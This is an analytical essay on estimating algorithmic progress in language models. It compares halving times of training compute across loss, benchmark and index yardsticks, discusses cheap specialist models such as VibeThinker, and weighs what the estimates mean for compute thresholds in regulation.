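Imitation models were an early example. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters, who were mostly responding to style, found the models' answers competitive with ChatGPT's. More targeted tests showed that the models had closed little of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the training answers did not cover well.

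Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Model, Big Logic*, present a more impressive case. Their model, VibeThinker-1.5B, comes from the Chinese social-media company Sina Weibo and has 1.5 billion parameters. It beat the first version of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion, on three sets of competition mathematics problems. In June 2026, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VibeThinker-3B*, reported on a successor with 3 billion parameters that roughly matches the newer DeepSeek V3.2 on several mathematics tests. (AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.)

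| Test | VibeThinker-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1 | VibeThinker-3B | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 74.4 | 70.0 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| AIME 2026 | – | – | 94.3 | 94.2 |
| HMMT 2025 | 50.4 | 41.7 | 89.3 | 90.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (version 5 for the first pair, 6 for the second) | 55.9 | 65.9 | 80.2 | 80.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 46.7 | 71.5 | 70.2 | 82.4 |

The smaller VibeThinker model scores 25 points below DeepSeek-R1 on GPQA Diamond, which requires a lot of scientific knowledge. Using Denain's slope of 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute, that gap corresponds to roughly a hundredfold difference in compute, but the slope comes from much larger models and may not apply here.

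*Tiny Model, Big Logic* compares the $7,800 cost of post-training VibeThinker-1.5B with $294,000 for post-training DeepSeek-R1, a 38-fold difference. The abstract calls the $7,800 a total training cost, but it excludes the cost of training the Alibaba mathematics model that VibeThinker-1.5B started from. Epoch AI estimates that pre-training used to account for 90 to 99% of total training compute. If that held here, the whole model would have cost between $78,000 and $780,000. DeepSeek-R1's total would also be higher with pre-training included, so the 38-fold ratio can't be used to calculate a halving time.

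Xu and colleagues explain the pattern by hypothesizing that mathematical reasoning and broad knowledge use parameters differently. On this view, solving a mathematics problem takes search, checking and correction, which a small network can learn and reuse. Broad knowledge takes storage, because one fact rarely helps a model recall another. If so, broad knowledge is the expensive skill, as in the invented example, and a developer who wants to match a score cheaply will drop it first. Extra inference compute also seems to help more with mathematics than with broad knowledge. When VibeThinker-3B generated 32 solutions to each problem and checked their main claims, its error rate fell by half on AIME 2026, from 5.7% to 2.9%, but by only about a tenth on GPQA Diamond.

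The order of models can even reverse from one test to another. Google's Gemma 4, with 12 billion parameters, scores 77.5 on AIME 2026 and 78.8 on GPQA Diamond, while VibeThinker-3B scores 94.3 and 70.2. Which one is more capable depends on how much each test counts.

An index may not show the difference. The 2026 paper has scores for VibeThinker-3B and DeepSeek V3.2 on ten tests, five of them in mathematics. The plain averages are close, at 80.2 and 81.7. If mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction-following each get a quarter of the weight, the averages are 75.6 and 78.5. If knowledge gets half the weight and the other three areas share the rest, the averages are 73.8 and 79.8.

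The Tiny Recursive Model is a more extreme case. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced this network, which has about 7 million parameters and solves a puzzle by repeatedly revising its answer. It scores 45% on the first version of ARC-AGI, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Its predecessor, with 27 million parameters, had scored 40.3%, which *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) describes as better than many commercial language models.

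The Tiny Recursive Model's 45% on ARC-AGI corresponds to an ECI of about 144 on Epoch AI's published curve. A general model with that ECI should score around 48% on WeirdML, which tests models on writing machine-learning code. The Tiny Recursive Model only works on puzzles and can't write anything. Its score also falls to 8% on ARC-AGI-2, the harder second version, so it doesn't reliably match general models even on puzzles. Ho and colleagues' rule that a model needs scores on more than three benchmarks excludes such cases, but a study that holds a single ARC-AGI score fixed could include them.

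Parameter counts can also make these models look cheaper to train than they are. A small network that runs many times on the same puzzle uses more compute per example than a network of the same size that runs once. Training compute also depends on the number of examples and passes over them.

Epoch AI's statement that DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities is a milder example of the same problem. The 97% is DistilBERT's score on one suite of language-understanding tests divided by BERT's score. It doesn't mean DistilBERT can do 97% of what BERT can do. Even as a summary of the tests, a ratio of scores can make the smaller model look closer to BERT than it is. If BERT scored 80% on a yes-or-no test and the smaller model scored 77.6%, the ratio would be 97%. But guessing gives 50%, so the smaller model would have kept only 92% of BERT's improvement over guessing.

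### How far improvements carry over

Cheap models can be good at more than tests. Xu and colleagues ran VibeThinker-3B on new problems from programming contests that the website LeetCode held between late April and the end of May 2026. It passed 123 of 128 first attempts, compared with 124 for Gemini 3 Flash and 122 for GPT-5.2. There were only 32 different problems, with four attempts at each, but leaked answers are unlikely to explain the result.

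Training on one kind of task can also improve performance on another. VibeThinker-1.5B's base model scored 16.4 on GPQA Diamond, and the finished model scored 46.7 after training that concentrated on mathematics and code. The base model scored below the 25 that guessing would give, so part of the gain probably came from learning to answer in the right format, but the finished model scored well above 25.

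The evidence is stronger for general-purpose models. Ruan and colleagues used GPT-4's scores on simpler benchmarks to predict how well it would do on agent tasks. They fitted the relation only to models weaker than GPT-3.5. Such a prediction would hardly be possible if gains on standard tests were unrelated to gains elsewhere.

This supports Ho's view that tuning for benchmarks should lower estimates of progress only slightly. He also notes in the Epoch AI newsletter that the forecaster Ajeya Cotra reduced her estimate of the pace of software progress partly because of this concern. Ho's judgement seems reasonable for estimates based on broad indexes and on models that large developers sell for general use. It is harder to accept for a trend line fitted to the cheapest models that reach a given score, because a single model such as VibeThinker or Tiny Recursive Model can set the record. Excluding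 models built for one task would help, but there is no clear boundary, since every developer now puts extra work into mathematics and code.

### What should count as a match

The strictest definition requires the cheaper model to do at least as well as the original on every test. This avoids having to decide how much each test should count, since being better at one skill can't make up for being worse at another. VibeThinker-3B would not meet this definition when compared with DeepSeek V3.2, because it matches or beats that model on only three of the ten tests.

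Almost any model would fail this requirement if it were applied literally, though. If two models are equally good and chance decides which scores higher on each of ten tests, the newer one will score higher on all ten about once in a thousand comparisons. A usable version has to allow for small shortfalls, and to accept an equally good model 95% of the time across ten tests, the allowance would have to be about 2.6 standard errors on each. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so for two models with scores like these the allowance would be around 11 points if their errors were unrelated. VibeThinker-3B is 12 points behind, which would barely count as a failure. Comparing the models question by question would usually reduce the allowance, and so would longer tests.

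The rule also depends on which tests are on the list. Adding an obscure test that the original model happened to do well on could delay the match by years, although no user would miss the ability it measures.

Another approach is to require equal scores on tests that neither developer saw during training. This is closer to what people mean by matching a model, and it makes preparing for particular questions much less useful. But new questions aren't necessarily a new kind of task. The LeetCode problems were new, but they were still contest programming, which VibeThinker-3B had practised. GLM-5, which has 744 billion parameters, beats it on LiveCodeBench by 85.5 to 80.2 but passed only 98 of 128 attempts in the LeetCode contests. Judged on those contests alone, the 3-billion-parameter model would be far ahead of GLM-5, although it is 16 points behind on GPQA Diamond.

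A better comparison would draw tests at random from a wide range of work after both models were finished. A developer could then save less by leaving skills out, because any of them might be tested. Epoch AI suggests a similar way to test whether general capability is deep or contingent, which is to find an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual and see if it follows the common factor. But outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't be sure what is unusual for it. Zhu's method of hiding a benchmark offers a partial check. A researcher could fit the relation between benchmarks on general models, then see whether the cheap model scores far below the prediction on the hidden one.

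For some purposes, however, the relevant definition is equal performance on a single task. If the question is when a small group could train a model that helps to build a biological weapon, it doesn't matter whether that model can also translate Finnish. Dropping the other requirements can only lower the minimum compute needed, so a group may reach that point long before anyone can rebuild the whole original model. In the invented example, matching the one task took about 1,700 units of compute, compared with 11,000 for the full match. A regulator who used the stricter definition would expect the danger too late. In this case, the regulator needs to look for the same specialised models that distort a trend for general capability.

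Even when only one task matters, the test has to measure that task. A multiple-choice test on virology might have the same weakness as test A, because a model could pass it without being able to help somebody whose experiment keeps failing. Helping with an experiment may also take broad knowledge, which is where the small models fall furthest behind. The methods behind VibeThinker depend on problems whose answers a program can check. Mathematics and contest programming provide millions of those, but no comparable automatic check exists for whether a laboratory procedure would work, so a cheap specialist may be much harder to train for that task than for a mathematics competition.

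## How far the choice of level changes the halving time

For language models, estimates of the yearly fall in training compute range from about 2× to nearly 60×, or halving times of ten months to two months. The table lists the main estimates and two older ones for image classifiers.

| Held fixed | Study | Models and years | Stage of training | Yearly fall | Halving time (months) | Interval for the yearly fall |
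|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's accuracy | Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | All | 1.7× | 16 | None given |
| ImageNet accuracy | Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classifiers, to 2022 | All | 2.5× | 9 | 1.4× to 8× (95%) |
| Loss | Gundlach and colleagues | Small experimental models, extrapolated to cover 2012–2023 | Pre-training | 2.2× | 10 | None given |
| Perplexity | Ho and colleagues | 231 models, 2012–2023 | Pre-training | 2.8× | 8 | 1.5× to 64× (95%) |
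| MMLU-Pro score | Mertens and colleagues | 809 models, 2022–2025 | Mostly pre-training | 3.5× | 6.7 | None given |
| MATH Level 5 score | Mertens and colleagues | Same period | Mostly pre-training | 4.4× | 5.6 | None given |
| Time horizon | Whitfill and colleagues | Leading models, 2019–2025 | Mostly pre-training | 3.5× | 6.6 | 1.9× to 37× (95%) |
| Capability index behind the ECI | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 179 models, to 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 6× | 4.7 | 1× to 50× (across model families) |
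| AAII | Scher, MIRI | 80 models, 2023–2025 | Mostly pre-training | 16× (median) or 57× (weighted average) | 3.0 or 2.1 | 2× to 200× (80%, around an overall guess of 20×) |

Mertens and colleagues report total savings of 7.5-fold on MMLU-Pro and 11-fold on MATH Level 5 (the hardest problems in the MATH set) between an early and a late group of models. The midpoints of the two periods are about 19.5 months apart, which gives the yearly figures above.

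Many of the scores come from models with post-training, but the compute figures cover "mostly pre-training", so gains from post-training appear to take almost no compute.

### What else differs between the estimates

Among the language-model estimates, the two that hold loss or perplexity fixed are the slowest and the two that use an index are the fastest. The measure of capability may not be the only cause, because the studies also differ in the years they cover, their treatment of post-training, their statistical methods and the models they sample.

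The perplexity data end in 2023, when Scher's data begin. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* applied the same test to four measures of capability from 2023 onwards. It found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of them: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. On those three, reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. These are rates of capability growth, not halving times, but they suggest that a study of recent models would find faster progress than a study ending in 2023, even if both held the same thing fixed.

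The effect of method is easiest to see in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, because its estimates all use one index. Depending on the method, they range from 2.7× to 20× a year, or from a halving time of 8.4 months to 2.8. That covers most of the range in the table. The paper also measures how fast capability rose with compute held roughly fixed. The median rise was 0.4 units a year, with results from 0.1 to 1.6. Using the paper's slope of 0.168, the median converts to a yearly reduction in compute of about 11×.

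The choice of models can matter as much as the choice of level. Averaged over the full two and a half years of data, the least compute used to reach 15% on MMLU-Pro fell about 5× a year among major developers and 36× a year with small developers included.

### Changing only the yardstick

Most of these studies estimate algorithmic progress as a residual, the part of the rise in capability that extra compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compares this to the way economists estimate productivity growth, as the growth left over after accounting for extra labour and capital. The calculations for the capability index and for time horizon both come down to

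ln r = g/k − c

Here r is the yearly fall in compute needed, g is the yearly rise in the measure of capability, k is the rise in that measure per unit increase in ln(compute) when methods stay the same, and c is the yearly growth of ln(compute). If two measures cover the same models and dates, c is the same for both, so any difference in r comes entirely from g/k.

Comparing published figures doesn't meet that condition. Suppose training compute grew 4.5× a year. The *Rosetta Stone* values of 0.55 for g and 0.168 for k then give an r of 5.9. A time horizon that doubles every seven months, with Whitfill and colleagues' slope of 0.454, gives 3.0, so progress seems twice as fast on the index. But the seven-month trend goes back to 2019. A horizon that doubles every four months, closer to the pace since 2024, gives 22, so which measure shows faster progress depends on the period.

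For a clean comparison, researchers would take one set of models with known training compute, score every model on every yardstick, and fit the same equation each time. The models would need open weights, because measuring loss requires their output probabilities. The fixed level on each yardstick would be one reference model's result, such as the loss, MMLU-Pro score and time horizon of Llama 2 70B. To get an interval for the difference between the rates, the researchers would repeatedly resample the models, use the same sample for every yardstick, and record the difference each time. A mistake in one model's compute would shift all the rates and partly cancel out. Testing each model before and after post-training would show how much of the difference comes from that stage.

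Nobody seems to have published a comparison of halving times across loss, benchmarks, an index and time horizon. But Erdil and Besiroglu varied only the threshold on ImageNet, and the halving time changed more than tenfold. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* treats the benchmark and the threshold as a pair because the result is sensitive to both.

Mertens and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of the benchmark, because they repeated their whole MMLU-Pro analysis on MATH Level 5. The halving time was about a month shorter on MATH Level 5, though part of that difference could come from the choice of models if the two tests don't cover the same ones. The spread between individual models changed much more. After adjusting for developer and release date, a model at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th percentile on MMLU-Pro,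 and 186 times as efficient on MATH Level 5. A study that follows the cheapest model at each score depends on unusually efficient models, so its results may be more sensitive to the choice of test than the results of this regression.

Comparing two of the studies also nearly isolates the effect of changing the capability index. Scher describes the direct comparison in the *Rosetta Stone* appendix as basically the same method as his own. The median is 10× a year in that appendix and 16× a year in Scher's study, which uses the AAII, although one study used bands of capability and the other used thresholds.

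| What changed | What stayed about the same | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro to MATH Level 5 | Method and dates | 3.5× to 4.4× |
| *Rosetta Stone* index to AAII | Method | 10× to 16× |
| Slope from all models to regression on compute and date | Index and scores | 2.7× to 20× |
| Major developers to all developers | Test, threshold and method | 5× to 36× |

Yearly rates of 3× and 60× differ by a factor of 20. Changing the method or the sample changed the yearly rate by a factor of about seven, while changing the test or the index changed it by a factor of 1.3 or 1.6. The choice among measures based on test scores has therefore probably mattered less than the method and the sample, unless the threshold is near the limit of what models can do. This may not be true of the choice between loss and test scores. Nobody has varied that choice alone, but better data and post-training are reasons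 to expect it to have a larger effect.

Epoch AI now publishes versions of the ECI for mathematics and software engineering, which would be a good starting point. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 166 to 164 on the general ECI but trailed it 164 to 167 on the software version.

### Byrnes's critique

Estimates can also agree without measuring the same thing. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, lists three claims with similar halving times:

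- eight months, for the training compute needed to reach a given perplexity
- six months, from a guess of 4× a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who used the dollars needed to reach a score on a coding task as his example
- seven and a half months, from *The Price of Progress*, for the cost of running open models at a given benchmark score, after dividing out cheaper hardware

Byrnes, who says he has no experience training language models, argues that each figure has a different explanation. He attributes the first mostly to scale dependence. He argues that if the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold between 2018 and 2025 only because developers used more compute, the perplexity study would report that as progress of 1.4× a year.

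One commenter doubted this because the data after 2018 include transformers of many sizes and release dates. If later models were no better than earlier ones at equal compute, the fit should show no progress. That seems right in principle, but the effects of compute and release date are hard to separate in practice.

Amodei's figure of 4× a year would mean a 16,000-fold saving over seven years, which Byrnes finds implausible. He suspects double counting. If a company buys more chips, its utilisation (the share of their peak speed that training achieves) might drop from 60% to 40%, and engineers might then restore it. Calling that recovery a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain counts it twice if the estimate of compute growth already assumes 60% utilisation. Commenters replied that Amodei was only talking about the current rate, but Byrnes still reads him as claiming at least a 3,000-fold saving over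 the seven years. Amodei also claims that progress has sped up, but his earlier figure, 1.68× a year from 2020, matches the AlexNet halving time of 16 months, so he was comparing image classifiers with language models.

Byrnes attributes the third figure mainly to distillation. A commenter objected that inventing distillation improves small models only once. Byrnes replied that the teacher models keep improving, so a 40-billion-parameter student of a newer model might match a 100-billion-parameter student of an older one.

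He sorts progress into five categories. The last two columns of the table below show how much each would affect the two main kinds of yardstick when cost means training compute.

| Category | Byrnes's estimate | Fixed loss | Fixed test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learning algorithm | The transformer, then probably under 10× since 2018 | Yes | Yes |
| Methods that allow longer contexts | Important but unknown | Partly | Mainly on long tasks |
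| Engineering for particular hardware | Perhaps 20× over a crude first version, with a ceiling | No | No |
| Better data, including distillation | Important but unknown | Slightly | Yes |
| Post-training, reasoning, images and tools | Not really measurable as efficiency | No | Yes |

Commenters challenged several of these entries. One argued that post-training can be measured as efficiency, since a small model with post-training can match a larger one without it. Ho and Berg used this approach to estimate a tenfold gain from reasoning training. The same commenter doubted that data and algorithms can be separated, because the tasks developers now use for reinforcement learning would be useless without the training method.

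Another commenter listed many recent techniques that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including a new optimiser that might alone save a factor of two. One of the researchers replied that their study only covers innovations up to 2023. The commenter also noted that Gopher, a 2021 model family from DeepMind, reached the same HellaSwag scores as two open families from 2023 with about a tenth of the compute, and took this as evidence of better algorithms. Byrnes thought data was at least as likely an explanation, because Gopher's training dataset contained about 20 times as much text from books.

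Byrnes did rewrite the part of his essay on hardware engineering in response to evidence. Published utilisation figures for large training runs rose from 30% in 2019 to between 38% and 55% in more recent runs, a gain of less than twofold. He accepted that much of this engineering only offsets the difficulty of running larger clusters.

He also guesses why matching GPT-2 became 600 times cheaper with nanochat: 6× from hardware prices, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from engineering and 8× from data. Without hardware and engineering, the saving is 40-fold in seven years at a fixed CORE score, a halving time of 16 months. If the better data did nothing for loss on a fixed text, the saving at fixed loss would be only fivefold, a halving time of 36 months. On these guesses, measuring at a fixed loss instead of a fixed CORE score more than doubles the halving time. However, the prices and rated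 speeds of the actual chips suggest that hardware contributed about 21× rather than 6×, which leaves much less for everything else.

### Ho's overall estimate

In his February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, Ho estimated progress at around 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. That is a halving time of about 3.6 months, with a range from about two months to a year. The estimate is meant to count all training compute, including post-training.

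Ho gives several reasons to believe progress is fast. Studies with different approaches all find that rates of several times a year are possible, and he doubts this is a coincidence. The comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b points to 2× to 5×. He also thinks existing estimates miss some of the gains from post-training. The only published trend for that stage is an informal figure of 3× a year from Anthropic, given without reasoning. Multiplying it by the 3× for perplexity would give 9×, but Ho does not derive his figure this way.

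Ho also explains why 10× might be too high. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at 10× a year their compute efficiency should differ by a factor of nearly a million, yet their designs are fairly similar. At 3× a year the factor would be about 650. He thinks better data and scale dependence could help explain a very large factor, but he isn't sure they are enough to account for it. He says his guess might change from one day to the next.

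Byrnes's critique weakens the argument from agreement between estimates, because similar rates for perplexity, dollars and running costs do not confirm one another. The evidence for "several times a year" still seems reasonable for test scores, where the estimates measure similar things, but it is much weaker for 10×, as Ho's interval reflects.

### How long a hundredfold fall takes

At a yearly rate of r, the compute needed for a fixed level falls 100-fold in ln 100 / ln r years.

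| Yearly fall | Time for a 100-fold fall | Total fall in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.2 years | 9-fold |
| 10× | 2.0 years | 100-fold |
| 60× | 1.1 years | 3,600-fold |

A government that revised its compute threshold for training runs every two years would have to divide it by 9 each time in the first case and by 3,600 in the last. Barnett, who cites this whole range in *The Closing Window*, considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, and expects that governments would need to restrict some AI research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

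The 3× and 60× figures measure different quantities, so they are not the lower and upper bounds of a single one. The 3× figure is for models up to 2023 at fixed perplexity, while the 60× figure is for later models at a fixed score on an index of tests and relies on subjective weights. Barnett's proposal depends on how fast the compute needed for a dangerous model is falling, which neither figure measures. He counts a model as dangerous if someone could modify it to cause catastrophic harm, so a suitable measure would have to include what the model can do after further training.

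### Matching the yardstick to the question

Loss is useful for pre-training research, such as testing whether a new optimiser saves compute, because it is sensitive to small gains. It is a poor guide to the overall progress of recent models because it does not capture gains from post-training.

A broad index is better for questions about general catch-up, such as when a second developer will be able to offer a model about as good overall. Someone who only cares about programming would do better with the software version of the ECI, since the general one can rank models differently.

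For a specific hazard, the capability should be defined by a specific task, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, with a limit on running costs. The model should be tested after whatever extra training a small group could afford. For the cost limit, METR (2026) describes a helpful measure, the lowest spending at which an agent reaches a target score. This measure has no finite value for a model that can't reach the score at any price. The alternative is to report the score at which extra spending stops helping, but some models' scores may never level off.

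Forecasts of AI research speeding itself up need more than one measure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* examines whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more chips or human researchers. In its model, this requires AI to take over new research tasks quickly enough and to do the tasks it has already taken over with less and less compute. The paper uses METR's time horizon for the first requirement and earlier estimates of efficiency on fixed tasks for the second.

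Those efficiency estimates differ by a factor of ten, and whether progress keeps accelerating depends largely on them. It does so in 49% of all the paper's simulations, in 85% of the fifth with the fastest efficiency progress, and in none of the fifth with the slowest. In the paper's model, "compute" means the compute needed to run automated researchers, but the perplexity and ImageNet studies among its sources measured the compute needed to train a model. A halving time for the cost of running a model at a fixed level of research ability would fit the question better.
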